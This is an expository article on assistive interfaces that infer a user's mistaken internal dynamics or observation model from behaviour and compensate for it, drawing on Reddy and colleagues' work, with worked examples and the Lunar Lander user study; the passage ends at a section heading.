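# Assisting People by Altering What They Observe or What Their Actions Produce

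## How a mistaken picture of the world leads to mistaken actions

People act on internal models of the world, which include expectations about what an observation means and what an action will do. When such a model is wrong, even a capable and attentive person can make bad decisions. Some assistive systems leave the person's model as it is and alter what the person sees or hears, so that a biased interpretation comes out correct, or alter what the person's actions produce, so that the actions do what the person expects. Much of the research concerns people who control machines remotely, and it draws on robotics, the psychology of intuitive physics and the neuroscience of movement.

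*Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) introduces the problem with an operator who flies a camera-carrying quadcopter by joystick and wants to find a herd of animals. If the pilot underestimates the craft's momentum, she may see the herd, hold the stick forward until the craft is nearly overhead, let go, and drift past. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) gives a robot's inertia as its example of something that people easily underestimate.

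The *state* is everything about the situation that matters to the task, which here means the craft's position, direction and speed, and the number of animals nearby. The pilot has no direct access to the state. She gets *observations*, here camera images, and combines them with her memory of how she has moved the stick to form a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible current states. Her *actions* are movements of the stick. A *reward* is a number that scores how good a result is for her, high for hovering over the herd and low for a crash. Her *policy* is the rule she uses to pick an action in each state.

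Reddy identifies two possible sources of error. The pilot's *internal observation model* is her sense of how likely a given image would be if the craft were in a given state. Her *internal dynamics model* is her expectation of what state will follow a given action. Misjudging momentum is a fault in the dynamics model. Faults in the observation model are just as common. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) mentions drivers who overestimate distances because of lens distortion, and operators of space robots who must work from images that arrive late and at irregular intervals.

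A mistaken observation model can cause the same bad action as a mistaken dynamics model. A pilot with perfect physical intuition who misjudges distance through a wide-angle lens will also let go of the stick too late. The dynamics model affects the pilot's belief about the current state too. In the standard rule for updating a belief, the new probability of a state is proportional to the probability of the latest observation in that state, multiplied by the probability that the craft has reached that state, given the previous belief and the last action. Computing the second factor requires a dynamics model, so a pilot who underestimates momentum will also misjudge where the craft is between one image and the next.

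### Sensible choices under a wrong model

Nobody picks the best option every time, and a model of the user has to allow for that. Researchers commonly assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

P(action a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(Q(s, a′)) over all available actions a′

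Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including the immediate reward and the rewards the person expects later. Suppose a pilot can brake now or a second later. If braking now is worth 3 and braking later is worth 0, she brakes now with probability e³ / (e³ + e⁰), or about 95 per cent. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the values, so if both options were worth 3, or both 0, she would choose each half the time.

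The user's dynamics model affects her choices through Q, because she works out the value of an action from the result she expects. Suppose that under the craft's real physics, braking now is worth 3 and braking later is worth 0. A pilot who underestimates momentum thinks that braking now would leave her short of the herd, so she values braking now at 0 and braking later at, say, 2. She then brakes late with probability 88 per cent. If an onlooker sees her brake late on five separate approaches, the chance of all five is about one in four million if he assumes she has the physics right, but slightly better than even if he assumes she has the mistaken model.

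The field's central assumption is that the user acts sensibly given what she believes, so a bad action can be evidence that her model of the world is wrong. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) contrasts this assumption with earlier methods, which attributed a person's errors to random noise, particular known biases in planning or attitudes to risk. An assistant that treats the pilot's overshoot as intentional will conclude that she wants to be beyond the herd and will help her get there. Reddy's thesis adds that psychologists are still cataloguing human biases, so nobody can write them all into a model of the user in advance. Inferring what a particular user believes avoids the need for a complete catalogue.

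A late brake could also come from an unusual goal, since a pilot who wanted to photograph the herd from the far side would brake late too. Reddy and his co-authors therefore estimate a user's internal model from tasks whose goal they already know.

### Evidence that internal models are wrong

Caramazza, McCloskey and Green (1981) showed people diagrams of a swinging pendulum and asked them to draw the path the ball would take if someone cut the cord at various points in the swing. Many of the drawings were badly wrong. Some people drew the ball continuing along its old arc for a while and then falling straight down. Reddy and colleagues cite this study for the claim that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia, which would make the quadcopter pilot a typical case.

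Smith, Battaglia and Vul complicated this picture in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, which repeated the drawing task and analysed the answers of 32 students. Only 22 per cent drew roughly correct paths and 6 per cent drew perfect ones, and the errors varied widely from person to person. But the same students had already solved the same physical problem in two computer games. In one they moved a bucket to catch the ball after the cord was gone, and in the other they chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would drop into a fixed bucket. The screen hid the ball's flight, and the students learned only whether they had hit or missed. A model with correct Newtonian mechanics and some uncertainty best fitted the play of 24 of the 32 students. A wrong rule was the best fit for each of the other eight, but none of them drew paths that matched that rule.

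The 1981 drawings are weak evidence about a pilot, because her task is to act rather than draw. Smith and colleagues also found that the students' misses in the games were systematic. When catching, for instance, they tended to place the bucket too near the centre of the screen. The correct-physics model reproduced these misses, because uncertainty about the scene shifts the best guess in a systematic way. Systematic errors therefore don't prove that a person's dynamics model is wrong, and an assistant that assumes they do may correct the wrong thing.

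*Tangled Physics*, a paper on how people reason about knots, describes a leading view that the early failures came from contrived and impoverished tasks. Vicovaro (2023), in *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, reviews the evidence and accepts only part of this view. Realistic and moving scenes generally improve people's judgments, but some errors persist when people act. In one experiment, people walked in a straight line holding a ball and tried to drop it on a target on the floor. About half released it directly above the target and missed, as if the ball would lose its forward motion on leaving the hand. People sometimes act on a wrong model of motion, but an assistant has to find out case by case which people do this and in which tasks.

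The most exact measurement comes from monkeys. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, trained two rhesus monkeys to steer a cursor to targets through a brain-machine interface, a device that converts recorded brain activity into movement on a screen. The experimenters set the conversion themselves, so they knew the real dynamics completely:

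next cursor state = A × last cursor state + B × neural activity + b

Golub and colleagues supposed that each monkey had its own version of this rule, with its own values of A, B and b. The monkey used that version to predict where the cursor was at each moment, and aimed straight at the target from there. The monkeys needed some such prediction because visual information took 100 milliseconds to affect one monkey's commands and 133 milliseconds to affect the other's, yet both aimed from roughly where the cursor was at that instant. The researchers then searched for the values that made the recorded activity most consistent with straight aiming.

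On held-out trials, the mismatch between the monkey's model of the cursor and the cursor's real behaviour explained roughly 65 per cent of the movement errors, 70 per cent in one monkey and 59 in the other. Both monkeys were already skilled at the task and reached nearly every target. Even on trials where the cursor wandered, the monkey's commands mostly pointed at the target when the researchers interpreted them using the monkey's own model.

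The 65 per cent figure depends on the assumption of straight aiming, and Golub and colleagues do not rule out neural noise or lapses of attention as causes of some of the error. To test whether noise could produce the whole result, they simulated noisy commands from an animal with a correct model. In the simulation, the fitted internal model made the errors look larger, the opposite of what they saw in the real data. They also found that an internal model fitted to the cursor's velocity alone did not explain the errors. The signs of the mistaken model were in the commands, which came from tens of neurons at once. This matters for assistance because a joystick gives an assistant much less information about what its user is trying to do.

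### What an assistant can do about it

Once an assistant has reason to think that the pilot misjudges momentum or misreads her instruments, it has five broad options.

- Train the user. Internal models change with experience: a pilot who thinks that the craft has no inertia pushes the stick, sees it lag behind, and revises her view. Tian and colleagues planned a robot arm's movements so as to speed up this learning, and their user study suggests that this can make people better at controlling the arm. Training takes time, though, and some errors resist it. Vicovaro notes that even fourth-year physics students can hold wrong ideas about motion under gravity.
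- Tell the user. The words on a car's side mirror, warning that objects may be closer than they appear, do this. The driver still has to make the correction herself, at speed.
- Change the observations. In a lunar-lander video game, the assistant that Reddy and colleagues built for their 2020 paper learned to exaggerate the tilt indicator. Players did better, possibly because people tend to underestimate tilt.
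- Change the outcomes. The assistant works out where the pilot expected her stick movement to take the craft, and then issues whatever command really takes it there.
- Take over. The assistant infers the goal and flies to it alone, which helps only if it has inferred the right one.

Changing outcomes and changing observations are easy to confuse, because in both cases a machine alters what passes between the person and the world, but they have opposite aims. An assistant that alters outcomes makes the world behave as the user expects. The pilot lets go of the stick late, as she always does, and the assistant brakes for her, so the craft still stops over the herd. Her idea of momentum is still wrong, but it describes the assisted craft well enough for her to fly it. An assistant that alters observations usually doesn't change the world itself. The craft drifts and tilts as it would have without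 help. The assistant changes the display so that the pilot infers the craft's true state even though she misreads the display, and she still chooses what to do next.

Both methods need a way to say how closely two probability distributions match, and both use the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For distributions P and Q over the same possibilities it is

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over all x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

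The KL divergence from P to Q is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose the craft is either tilting or level. The assistant, which has better sensors, gives tilting a probability of 0.9, and the pilot gives it 0.5. The divergence from the assistant's belief to the pilot's is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If a changed display moves the pilot to 0.8, the divergence drops to about 0.04. If she were confidently wrong and gave tilting only 0.1, it would be about 1.76. The order of the distributions matters. In the first case, putting the pilot's belief before the assistant's gives about 0.51 instead of 0.37.

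In the 2020 paper, the assistant picks the observation that it predicts will bring the user's belief closest to its own. In the 2018 paper, it picks the action whose actual result would be closest to what the user expected.

Feeding the user evidence for a false belief differs from both, although it can use the same method. For example, a pilot might read every tilt as half its true size while her craft is tilting by 20 degrees. An accurate display would lead her to believe the tilt is 10 degrees. A display of 40 degrees would lead her to the correct belief, 20, though whether showing her a false number is deception is a separate ethical question. A display of 10 degrees would lead her to believe the tilt is 5 and make her feel safer than she is. The calculation that finds the helpful display would also find the harmful one if someone replaced the assistant's honest estimate with a different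 target belief. Bad sensors can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If the assistant wrongly estimates the tilt at 5 degrees, it will show 10, and the pilot will also believe the tilt is 5.

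## Inferring the user's internal model from behaviour

An assistant that compensates for a pilot's mistaken idea of momentum must first estimate that idea from her actions. Asking her would help little, because she doesn't know she is wrong, and few people could say in numbers how far they expect a craft to drift.

Engineers usually learn how a machine moves by recording many examples of a state, an action and the state that followed, then training a model to predict the next state from the other two. Trained on the pilot's flight log, such a model would describe the real craft rather than her expectations, because the log records where the craft went, not where she expected it to go. Reddy and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that each recorded action suggests a next state the user had in mind, but that state may never have occurred. The task is therefore to find the expectations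 under which her choices would have been sensible.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

Inverse soft Q-learning, the method in the 2018 paper, starts from tasks whose reward the assistant already knows, such as stopping over a series of marked spots. It assumes that the pilot is Boltzmann-rational and that her internal model stays the same while she flies. Reddy and colleagues think the second assumption is reasonable for people who have practised with a machine but still find it hard to control.

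A Boltzmann-rational user's choices depend on Q(s, a), the value she places on each action. The *soft Bellman equation* connects this value to what she expects to happen:

Q(s, a) = average, over next states s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a), of [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

V(s) = ln(sum over all actions a of exp(Q(s, a)))

T is her internal dynamics model, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability she assigns to reaching state s′ if she takes action a in state s. R is the reward for the step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. V(s) is the value of being in state s before she chooses an action. It is close to the value of the best action, and a little higher when several actions are good. If two actions are worth 3 and 0, V(s) is 3.05, and if both are worth 3, it is 3.69.

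Researchers usually put the real physics in place of T and solve for an unknown R, a problem known as *inverse reinforcement learning*. Reddy and his co-authors hold R fixed and solve for T. Any candidate T implies a set of Q values for each task, and those values imply a probability for every action the user took. The best T is the one that makes her recorded actions most probable:

minimise the sum, over tasks i and recorded pairs (s, a), of −ln P_i(a | s)

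subject to δ_i(s, a) = 0 for every task i, state s and action a

The sum is small when the recorded actions are probable. The *soft Bellman error* δ_i(s, a) is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation for task i. Forcing this error to zero ensures that the Q values are those of someone who believes T and wants the reward for that task. Without this constraint, the algorithm would pick whatever Q values fitted the actions, and T would have no effect. Each task has its own Q values, but all the tasks share one T.

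Satisfying the constraint exactly is hard, so the algorithm replaces it with a penalty and minimises

sum of −ln P_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) × sum of δ_i(s, a)²

The constant ρ controls how heavily inconsistency is penalised. A small ρ lets the Q values fit the actions while being inconsistent with the model of the world that is supposed to produce them, whereas a large ρ puts consistency before fit. When the states are continuous, as they are for a flying craft, the algorithm cannot add up the errors over all of them. It instead checks a sample of states and actions taken from random play, and uses a T that predicts a single next state rather than a distribution.

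Economists arrived at a similar formula when using people's choices over time to estimate what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an estimator that also rewards a good fit to behaviour and penalises squared Bellman errors, but its measure of fit includes the probability of the observed transitions. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the real probabilities, so one model can predict both the world and the choices. Inverse soft Q-learning has to leave out the real transitions because the beliefs of a pilot who is wrong about momentum don't match those probabilities.

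### Why one known task is not enough

If a user performs only one task, a model in which every action leads to the goal makes everything she does look sensible. Suppose three squares lie in a row, numbered 1 to 3, and a user in the middle square has one press of a button marked "left" or "right". The buttons work as marked, but she believes that the labels are swapped. A press that she expects to reach the target is worth 3 to her, and any other press is worth 0. When the target is square 3 she usually presses "left", and when it is square 1 she usually presses "right". Four candidate beliefs give these presses the following probabilities:

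| Candidate belief | "Left" when the target is square 3 | "Right" when the target is square 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are swapped | 95% | 95% |
| The labels are correct | 5% | 5% |
| Both buttons lead to square 3 | 50% | 50% |
| "Left" leads to square 3 and "right" does nothing | 95% | 50% |

The belief that both buttons lead to square 3 is consistent with any press, but predicts each one no better than a coin toss. The last belief in the table is harder to rule out. When square 3 is the only target, it fits her presses exactly as well as her true belief, that the labels are swapped, because under it the button she pressed also leads straight to the goal. Moving the target to square 1 distinguishes the two. After ten such presses on each task, the swapped labels explain her behaviour about 630 times better than the last belief does.

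Reddy and colleagues also propose a way to restrict the candidates in advance, which they call the *action intent prior*. It assumes that whatever the user expects from her action is something that some available action would really produce:

T(s′ | s, a) = sum over actions a* of T_real(s′ | s, a*) × f(a* | s, a)

Here f(a* | s, a) is the probability that a user who takes action a expects the result that action a* really has. The algorithm learns f rather than T directly. In the row of squares, every real button does something, so the prior excludes the last belief in the table, and the first task alone would be enough to identify the swapped labels.

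The prior also leaves much less to learn. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns in a decision problem with the number of facts that behaviour can supply. The same comparison can be made for a grid of 49 squares with four buttons, where a user's choices on one task give three independent probabilities per square, or 147 numbers. An unrestricted T needs a probability for every combination of square, button and next square, which comes to 9,408 independent numbers. Even 49 tasks supply only 7,203. The function f has 588 unknowns, which four tasks could in principle determine. These counts are a rough guide, since they ignore the rule that probabilities can't be negative.

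The restriction can also exclude the user's actual internal model. A pilot who thinks her craft has no inertia expects it to stop immediately when she lets go of the stick. Usually no stick input would make it do that, so no choice of f can represent her belief.

### Recovering errors planted in simulated users

Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated users whose mistakes they had chosen. One set of tests used a seven-by-seven grid in which any square could be the target. The users had scrambled labels for the four direction buttons, and the scrambling was either the same everywhere or different in different parts of the grid. The algorithm was given 1,000 attempts per task, and its estimate of what the users expected improved as the number of tasks grew. A uniform scramble was much easier to recover than one that varied. The action intent prior helped with the uniform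 scramble and had mixed effects on the varying one. The paper's main text attributes the prior's benefit to internal models that are close to reality, while the appendix attributes it to errors that are systematic. The grid results support the appendix's explanation, since the tests compared scrambling that was the same everywhere with scrambling that was not.

Another simulation resembles the quadcopter. The user had to bring a moving point to a target with four arrow keys. Each key press really changed the point's velocity, and the point then kept moving. The simulated user believed that a press moved the point directly and that inertia did not exist, so it swung back and forth around the target or left the screen. The algorithm had to estimate eight numbers between 0 and 1, which form four pairs because the horizontal and vertical directions each have their own:

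| Effect on the next moment | Real value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| Current velocity changes position | 1 | 1 |
| Current velocity carries over | 1 | 0 |
| A key press changes position directly | 0 | 1 |
| A key press changes velocity | 1 | 0 |

The recovered values match the planted belief. The algorithm had worked out from the user's failures that the user thought it was controlling velocity.

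The conditions were favourable, though. The simulated users chose their actions by the rule that the algorithm assumes, the true belief was among the candidates, and the moving-point test used 49,000 attempts. Later in the same paper, human players of a lunar-lander game made five attempts at each of nine tasks. Nobody knows a human player's real internal model, so researchers can check an estimate only indirectly, by how well it predicts the player's actions or helps to assist the player. Reddy and colleagues add that models with many more unknowns would need stronger restrictions than the ones they tried.

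Earlier methods restricted the candidate internal models further. Golub and colleagues applied one such method, internal model estimation, to monkeys steering a cursor. It handles linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards. Reddy and colleagues describe delayed feedback as the method's fundamental premise. Their own algorithm requires neither delayed feedback nor linear dynamics.

Rafferty and colleagues inferred students' misconceptions from their actions in settings such as educational games, and used the results to write personalised hints. Their algorithm picks from a fixed list of possible misconceptions. Reddy and colleagues present their own algorithm as more general because it can estimate continuous quantities, but they also used a list for the human lander players, drawing 100 random settings of the game's physics and estimating how much weight to give each one. A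 list is a sensible choice when data are scarce, but if it doesn't include the user's actual misconception, the algorithm can at best pick a similar one.

### Learning how a user forms beliefs

A user may understand a machine's dynamics and still misread its display. The 2020 paper by Reddy and colleagues applies the same reasoning to this kind of error. After each attempt the assistant asks the user what the task was and computes a near-optimal policy π for it. It then looks for a way of forming beliefs that would have led someone following π to take the actions she took. The probability of an action is

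P(action a) = sum over states s of π(a | s) × b_θ(s)

where b_θ(s) is the probability that the user gives to state s after everything she has seen and done. The unknown θ describes how she turns observations into beliefs, and the assistant picks the θ that makes all her recorded actions most probable together. Depending on how much the designers want to assume, θ can be a single number or all the weights of a neural network.

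Suppose a good player fires a thruster 95 per cent of the time when the craft is tilting and 5 per cent of the time when it is level. When the indicator shows a slight tilt, one player fires only 30 times out of 100. If b is the probability she assigns to the craft tilting, then 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b) = 0.30, so b is about 0.28. She acts as if she usually mistakes a slight tilt for no tilt.

Reddy and colleagues tested this by giving human participants an incomplete map. Participants had to navigate a small simulated world using messages about nearby objects, but their map left out a third of the 78 objects, so they could not use messages about those objects. The assistant had to learn how much weight participants gave to such messages, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and it correctly inferred 0. It needed data pooled from several participants because one person's data were too noisy, and pooling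 was valid only because everyone's map had the same gaps. In the lunar-lander game, where players brought their own biases, the assistant fitted two numbers to each player and found that players differed in how they read the tilt indicator. That result is harder to check because the researchers could not measure what the players believed. A neural-network version, with many more unknowns, worked on simulated users once it had enough data.

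The formula is limited because it treats the user as if she picks a state according to her belief and then acts as though she were sure of it. A pilot who is unsure whether she is tilting might prefer to wait for another image, but π doesn't account for this because it is a policy for someone who already knows the state and never needs to look again.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) lets the user's policy depend on the belief itself. Its simulated users had to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the matching object at one end of a corridor. At every step, each memory of the object had some chance of vanishing. Users with a 70 per cent chance of forgetting learned to go back and check, while users who forgot at once guessed without looking. The inference method tracks many hypotheses, each combining a rate of forgetting with a possible state of the user's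 memory, and gives more weight to those that predict the user's next move. After 100 steps, its average error was about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier estimates could be unstable. When the true rate was 0.4, for example, the method took a while to distinguish it from 0.6, because the two rates lead to similar behaviour.

The best kind of help also depended on the estimates. In a further simulation, an assistant learned to leave users with good memories mostly alone, to remind moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and to suggest actions to the most forgetful. Zhu and colleagues had no human participants, and they gave their method the rules of the world and the form that forgetting takes.

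### When the same action has several possible causes

Each of these methods rules out most possible causes of a mistake by assumption and attributes the mistake to the one that remains. The 2018 algorithm assumes that the user knows the current state and wants the stated reward, so it attributes every systematic error to her model of the dynamics. The 2020 algorithm assumes that her policy is near-optimal, so it attributes errors to her beliefs about the state. Suppose a pilot's camera images arrive a second late, so she lets go of the stick too late. From the same flights, the 2018 algorithm would infer that she underestimates momentum, and the 2020 algorithm, if delay were among its candidates, would infer that she treats old images as current. The flight log alone may not distinguish these explanations, but an engineer could do so by removing the delay and checking whether she still overshoots.

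An unusual goal is harder still to rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs, so it would include an internal dynamics model. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. To prove this, they choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

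Several explanations fit the behaviour of the pilot who drifts past the herd. She may want to hover over it and misjudge momentum, or she may want nothing and simply move the stick that way. She may be perfectly rational and want each stick movement for its own sake, or she may want to stay away from the herd and be very bad at avoiding it. The last explanation uses a general method, which reverses the sign of the reward and pairs it with a planner that does the opposite of what the original planner would do, so the behaviour stays the same.

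Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. In any reasonable programming language, they argue, the degenerate explanations are about as short as an explanation can be, and reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length. They conjecture that the explanation people would accept is longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. More observation doesn't help either, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly. Their solution is to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation cannot supply. They think people can understand one another because people share such assumptions.

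One such assumption is that the task is known. If the assistant knows that the pilot wants to stop over a marked spot, it can rule out the explanations in which she wants nothing or wants to stay away. Rawat and Rust cite a similar case from professional tennis, in which Anderson and colleagues estimated servers' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. They could do this because it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win, and because they restricted the form the beliefs could take.

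However, knowing the reward isn't enough to identify the planner. Observing the user on nine tasks with known rewards shows how the planner responds to those nine rewards, but strictly implies nothing about a tenth. Predicting behaviour on new tasks requires assuming that one internal model, combined with Boltzmann-rational choice, produces the user's behaviour on all of them. The stated reward may also be incomplete. A pilot told to reach a spot quickly may also want to avoid making the passengers sick, and the algorithm would attribute her gentle braking to her beliefs about physics.

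### Inferring goals from misguided demonstrations

Once an assistant has estimated the user's internal model, it can use that model to infer her goal on tasks where the reward is unknown. Reddy and colleagues tried this in the seven-by-seven grid with uniformly scrambled buttons. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes the user understands the buttons, so if she keeps pressing "left" because she thinks it will take her right, it infers that she wants to be on the left. The researchers first learned the user's model from tasks with known rewards, then held it fixed while inferring the rewards for other tasks. They scored the result by how much of the true reward a new policy collected when it pursued the inferred one. The standard method failed, and the two-step method recovered accurate rewards.

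A third method tried to learn the rewards and the internal model at the same time. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to the impossibility proof. The known tasks supply the information that is missing when the rewards and the internal model are both unknown.

The simulation assigned one reward to each square and none to the buttons, which also helped. Rawat and Rust note that an observer can always fit behaviour perfectly by assuming that the person enjoys doing whatever she does. In the grid, a liking for the "left" button would explain the user's presses just as well as a wish to be on the right. The difference appears only when an assistant pursues the inferred reward in the real grid, where pressing "left" takes it to the wrong side. Assigning rewards only to squares ruled out this mistake. Outside a simulation,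 though, people sometimes care about how they act as well as where they end up, and the restriction could then be wrong.

Errors in the estimated internal model also carry over into the inferred goals, and sometimes grow. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reviews the theory. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of behaviour almost always produces a wrong reward, and a 2023 result shows that in tasks with continuous actions, a tiny error in the model can produce an enormous error in the reward. A joystick is a continuous control, so an estimate of the pilot's internal model that predicts most of her movements may still be too inaccurate to reveal what she wants.

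Some recent work needs less knowledge of the user's beliefs. *GRAIL* (2026) recognises goals by imitating people's imperfect behaviour, so it allows for their habitual detours. In a test with six possible goals and a tenth of each path visible, its three versions scored between 0.42 and 0.47 on a recognition measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for an earlier method. Imitation may be enough for guessing where someone is going, but it doesn't reveal what she expected her actions to do, and an assistant needs to know that before it can make her actions produce the results she expected.

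The assistant can also ask the user about her goals. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) presents a planning system that looks for subgoals the user never mentioned, even without exact knowledge of her model of the task, and works out an optimal number of questions to ask her. The system was evaluated on standard planning problems and has not yet been studied with people. Questions about goals are easier for a user to answer than questions about her intuitive physics, and her answers would supply the known tasks that inverse soft Q-learning needs.

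## Changing what the user's actions produce

Once an assistant has an estimate of what a pilot expects from her controls, it can try to make the craft behave that way. Reddy and colleagues call their method *internal-to-real dynamics transfer*. It is a form of *shared autonomy*, in which the user's input and the assistant's decisions jointly determine what a machine does. The assistant reads the user's input and uses its estimate of her internal dynamics model to predict the state she expects next. It compares that state with what each available action would really do, and executes the action that comes closest:

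executed action = the action a that minimises D( T(s′ | s, a_user) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

Here a_user is the action the user chose, T is her internal dynamics model, T_real is the real physics, and D is the KL divergence. The assistant repeats the calculation at every step, starting from the craft's current state.

The formula contains no reward, so the assistant doesn't need to know whether the pilot is looking for a herd or a place to land. Earlier shared-autonomy methods needed a description of the task or feedback from the user. Transfer needs known tasks only while the assistant is learning T, before it starts helping. Transfer also needs an accurate model of the real physics. Because the assistant helps with whatever the pilot is trying to do next, it will help her fly to the wrong place if she is mistaken about where the herd is.

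Transfer works perfectly when some real action does exactly what the user expected. In the seven-by-seven grid with scrambled buttons, a simulated user might press "left" expecting to move right. The assistant presses "right" instead, so the divergence is zero and the user never sees the effect of the mistake.

If outcomes are certain and no action produces exactly the expected state, the formula can't rank the actions. Each distribution puts all its probability on a single state, and the KL divergence between two such distributions is infinite whenever their states differ, however slightly. One remedy is to add Gaussian noise with the same small standard deviation σ to every outcome. The divergence then becomes the squared distance between the two states divided by 2σ². The size of σ doesn't affect which action scores best, so the assistant can pick the action whose result is nearest to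 the expected state.

### A press to the right that becomes a push to the left

In the 2018 paper's moving-point simulation, a key press changes the point's velocity, but the user thinks it changes the point's position. This example shows how far the executed action can differ from the input. The numbers that follow are illustrative calculations based on the simulation's physics, not results from the paper.

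The point is at position 0.50 and is moving right at 0.03 per step. Each push changes its velocity by 0.01. The user presses right. She expects the point's existing motion to carry it 0.03 further, her press to add 0.01, and the point then to stop, because she believes inertia does not exist. She therefore expects position 0.54 and velocity 0. In reality a push has no effect on position until the following step, so all four keys put the point at 0.53:

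| Key executed | Position | Rightward velocity | Vertical velocity | Distance from expected state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Up or down | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.01 or −0.01 | 0.033 |
| Right | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.041 |

Pushing left, the opposite of what she pressed, gives the result nearest to what she expected. This is sensible help, since she expected the point to stop and only a left push slows it down. But the assistant couldn't produce the exact state she expected, because no key could put the point at 0.54 or stop it in one step.

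The example also shows a weakness of looking only one step ahead. If she had pressed left, she would have expected position 0.52 and velocity 0, and the assistant would again have pushed left. She always expects the point to stop, and no key affects its next position, so while the point is moving right, the assistant brakes whichever key she presses. Once the point is at rest, all four pushes are equally far from the state she expects, so her input matters only if the assistant breaks ties in favour of the key she pressed. Comparing positions one step later would fix this. For example, from rest at 0.56, a right push takes the point to 0.57 after two steps, which is where a user who pressed right expected it to be.

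Suppose the assistant does break ties in favour of the user's key, and she keeps pressing right:

| Presses | Position she expected at the start | With transfer | Without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

Without help, the point would leave the screen on the eighth press. With transfer, it stays close to her plan, but small mismatches accumulate, and after the third press it falls another 0.01 behind every two presses. A user can correct for this by watching the screen and starting each prediction from the point's actual position, unless she plans several presses in advance or her images arrive late. In the actual simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that assisted users tended to go directly to the target.

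A wrong estimate of the user's beliefs is more dangerous. Suppose she understands inertia and correctly presses right to speed up, expecting a velocity of 0.04. An assistant that attributes the no-inertia belief to her will push left and give her 0.02, and if she presses right twice more, the point will stop. The same could happen to a user who held the false belief when the assistant learned her model but no longer does. Transfer relies on the stationarity assumption that the user's internal model does not change while the assistant is working.

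### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and his co-authors tested transfer on 12 people, nine men and three women with an average age of 24. They played Lunar Lander, in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. After a short practice, each person made 45 attempts with assistance and 45 without. The researchers varied which condition came first so that practice would not favour either one.

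Some people therefore played with assistance before the researchers had seen them play without it. To assist each participant, the researchers used a model learned from the unassisted play of all previous participants. Afterwards they fitted a model to that person's own unassisted play and checked that it matched the one they had used. The researchers thus attributed the same mistaken understanding of the game to every participant, rather than tailoring the help to each one.

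Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. Game speed, which is how much time the simulation advances at each step, affected the quality of the learned model by far the most. A lower game speed makes forces weaker and motion slower. The model that best explained the players' actions had a lower game speed than the real game. This fits the researchers' impression that people played as though they underestimated gravity, and often hit the ground as a result.

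With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. An analysis of variance gave F(1,11) = 109.58 for successes and F(1,11) = 126.33 for crashes. If assistance had no effect, differences at least this large would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 such studies. The lander's average speed fell by 30 per cent, and the rate of switching between actions rose from 18 to 84 per minute. Reddy and colleagues think that faster switching between thrusters helped players keep the craft stable.

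Players also rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 | < .001 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 | < .0001 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 | < .001 |
| I didn't fly out of bounds | 1.67 | 3.08 | < .05 |
| I didn't run out of time | 5.17 | 6.17 | > .05 |
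| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 | < .001 |
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 | < .05 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 | < .01 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 | > .05 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 | < .01 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to transfer. The assistant could replace any key press with a different one, yet players did not feel that the game carried out their actions less faithfully. The score for *intended* actions nearly doubled, as expected if the craft was now going where they meant it to go. Players also felt that they understood the physics better, although nobody had taught them any, probably because the game now behaved more like the one they had imagined. Even assisted players tended to report crashing, so the help still left plenty of room for improvement.

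### How much of the gain came from slowing the lander?

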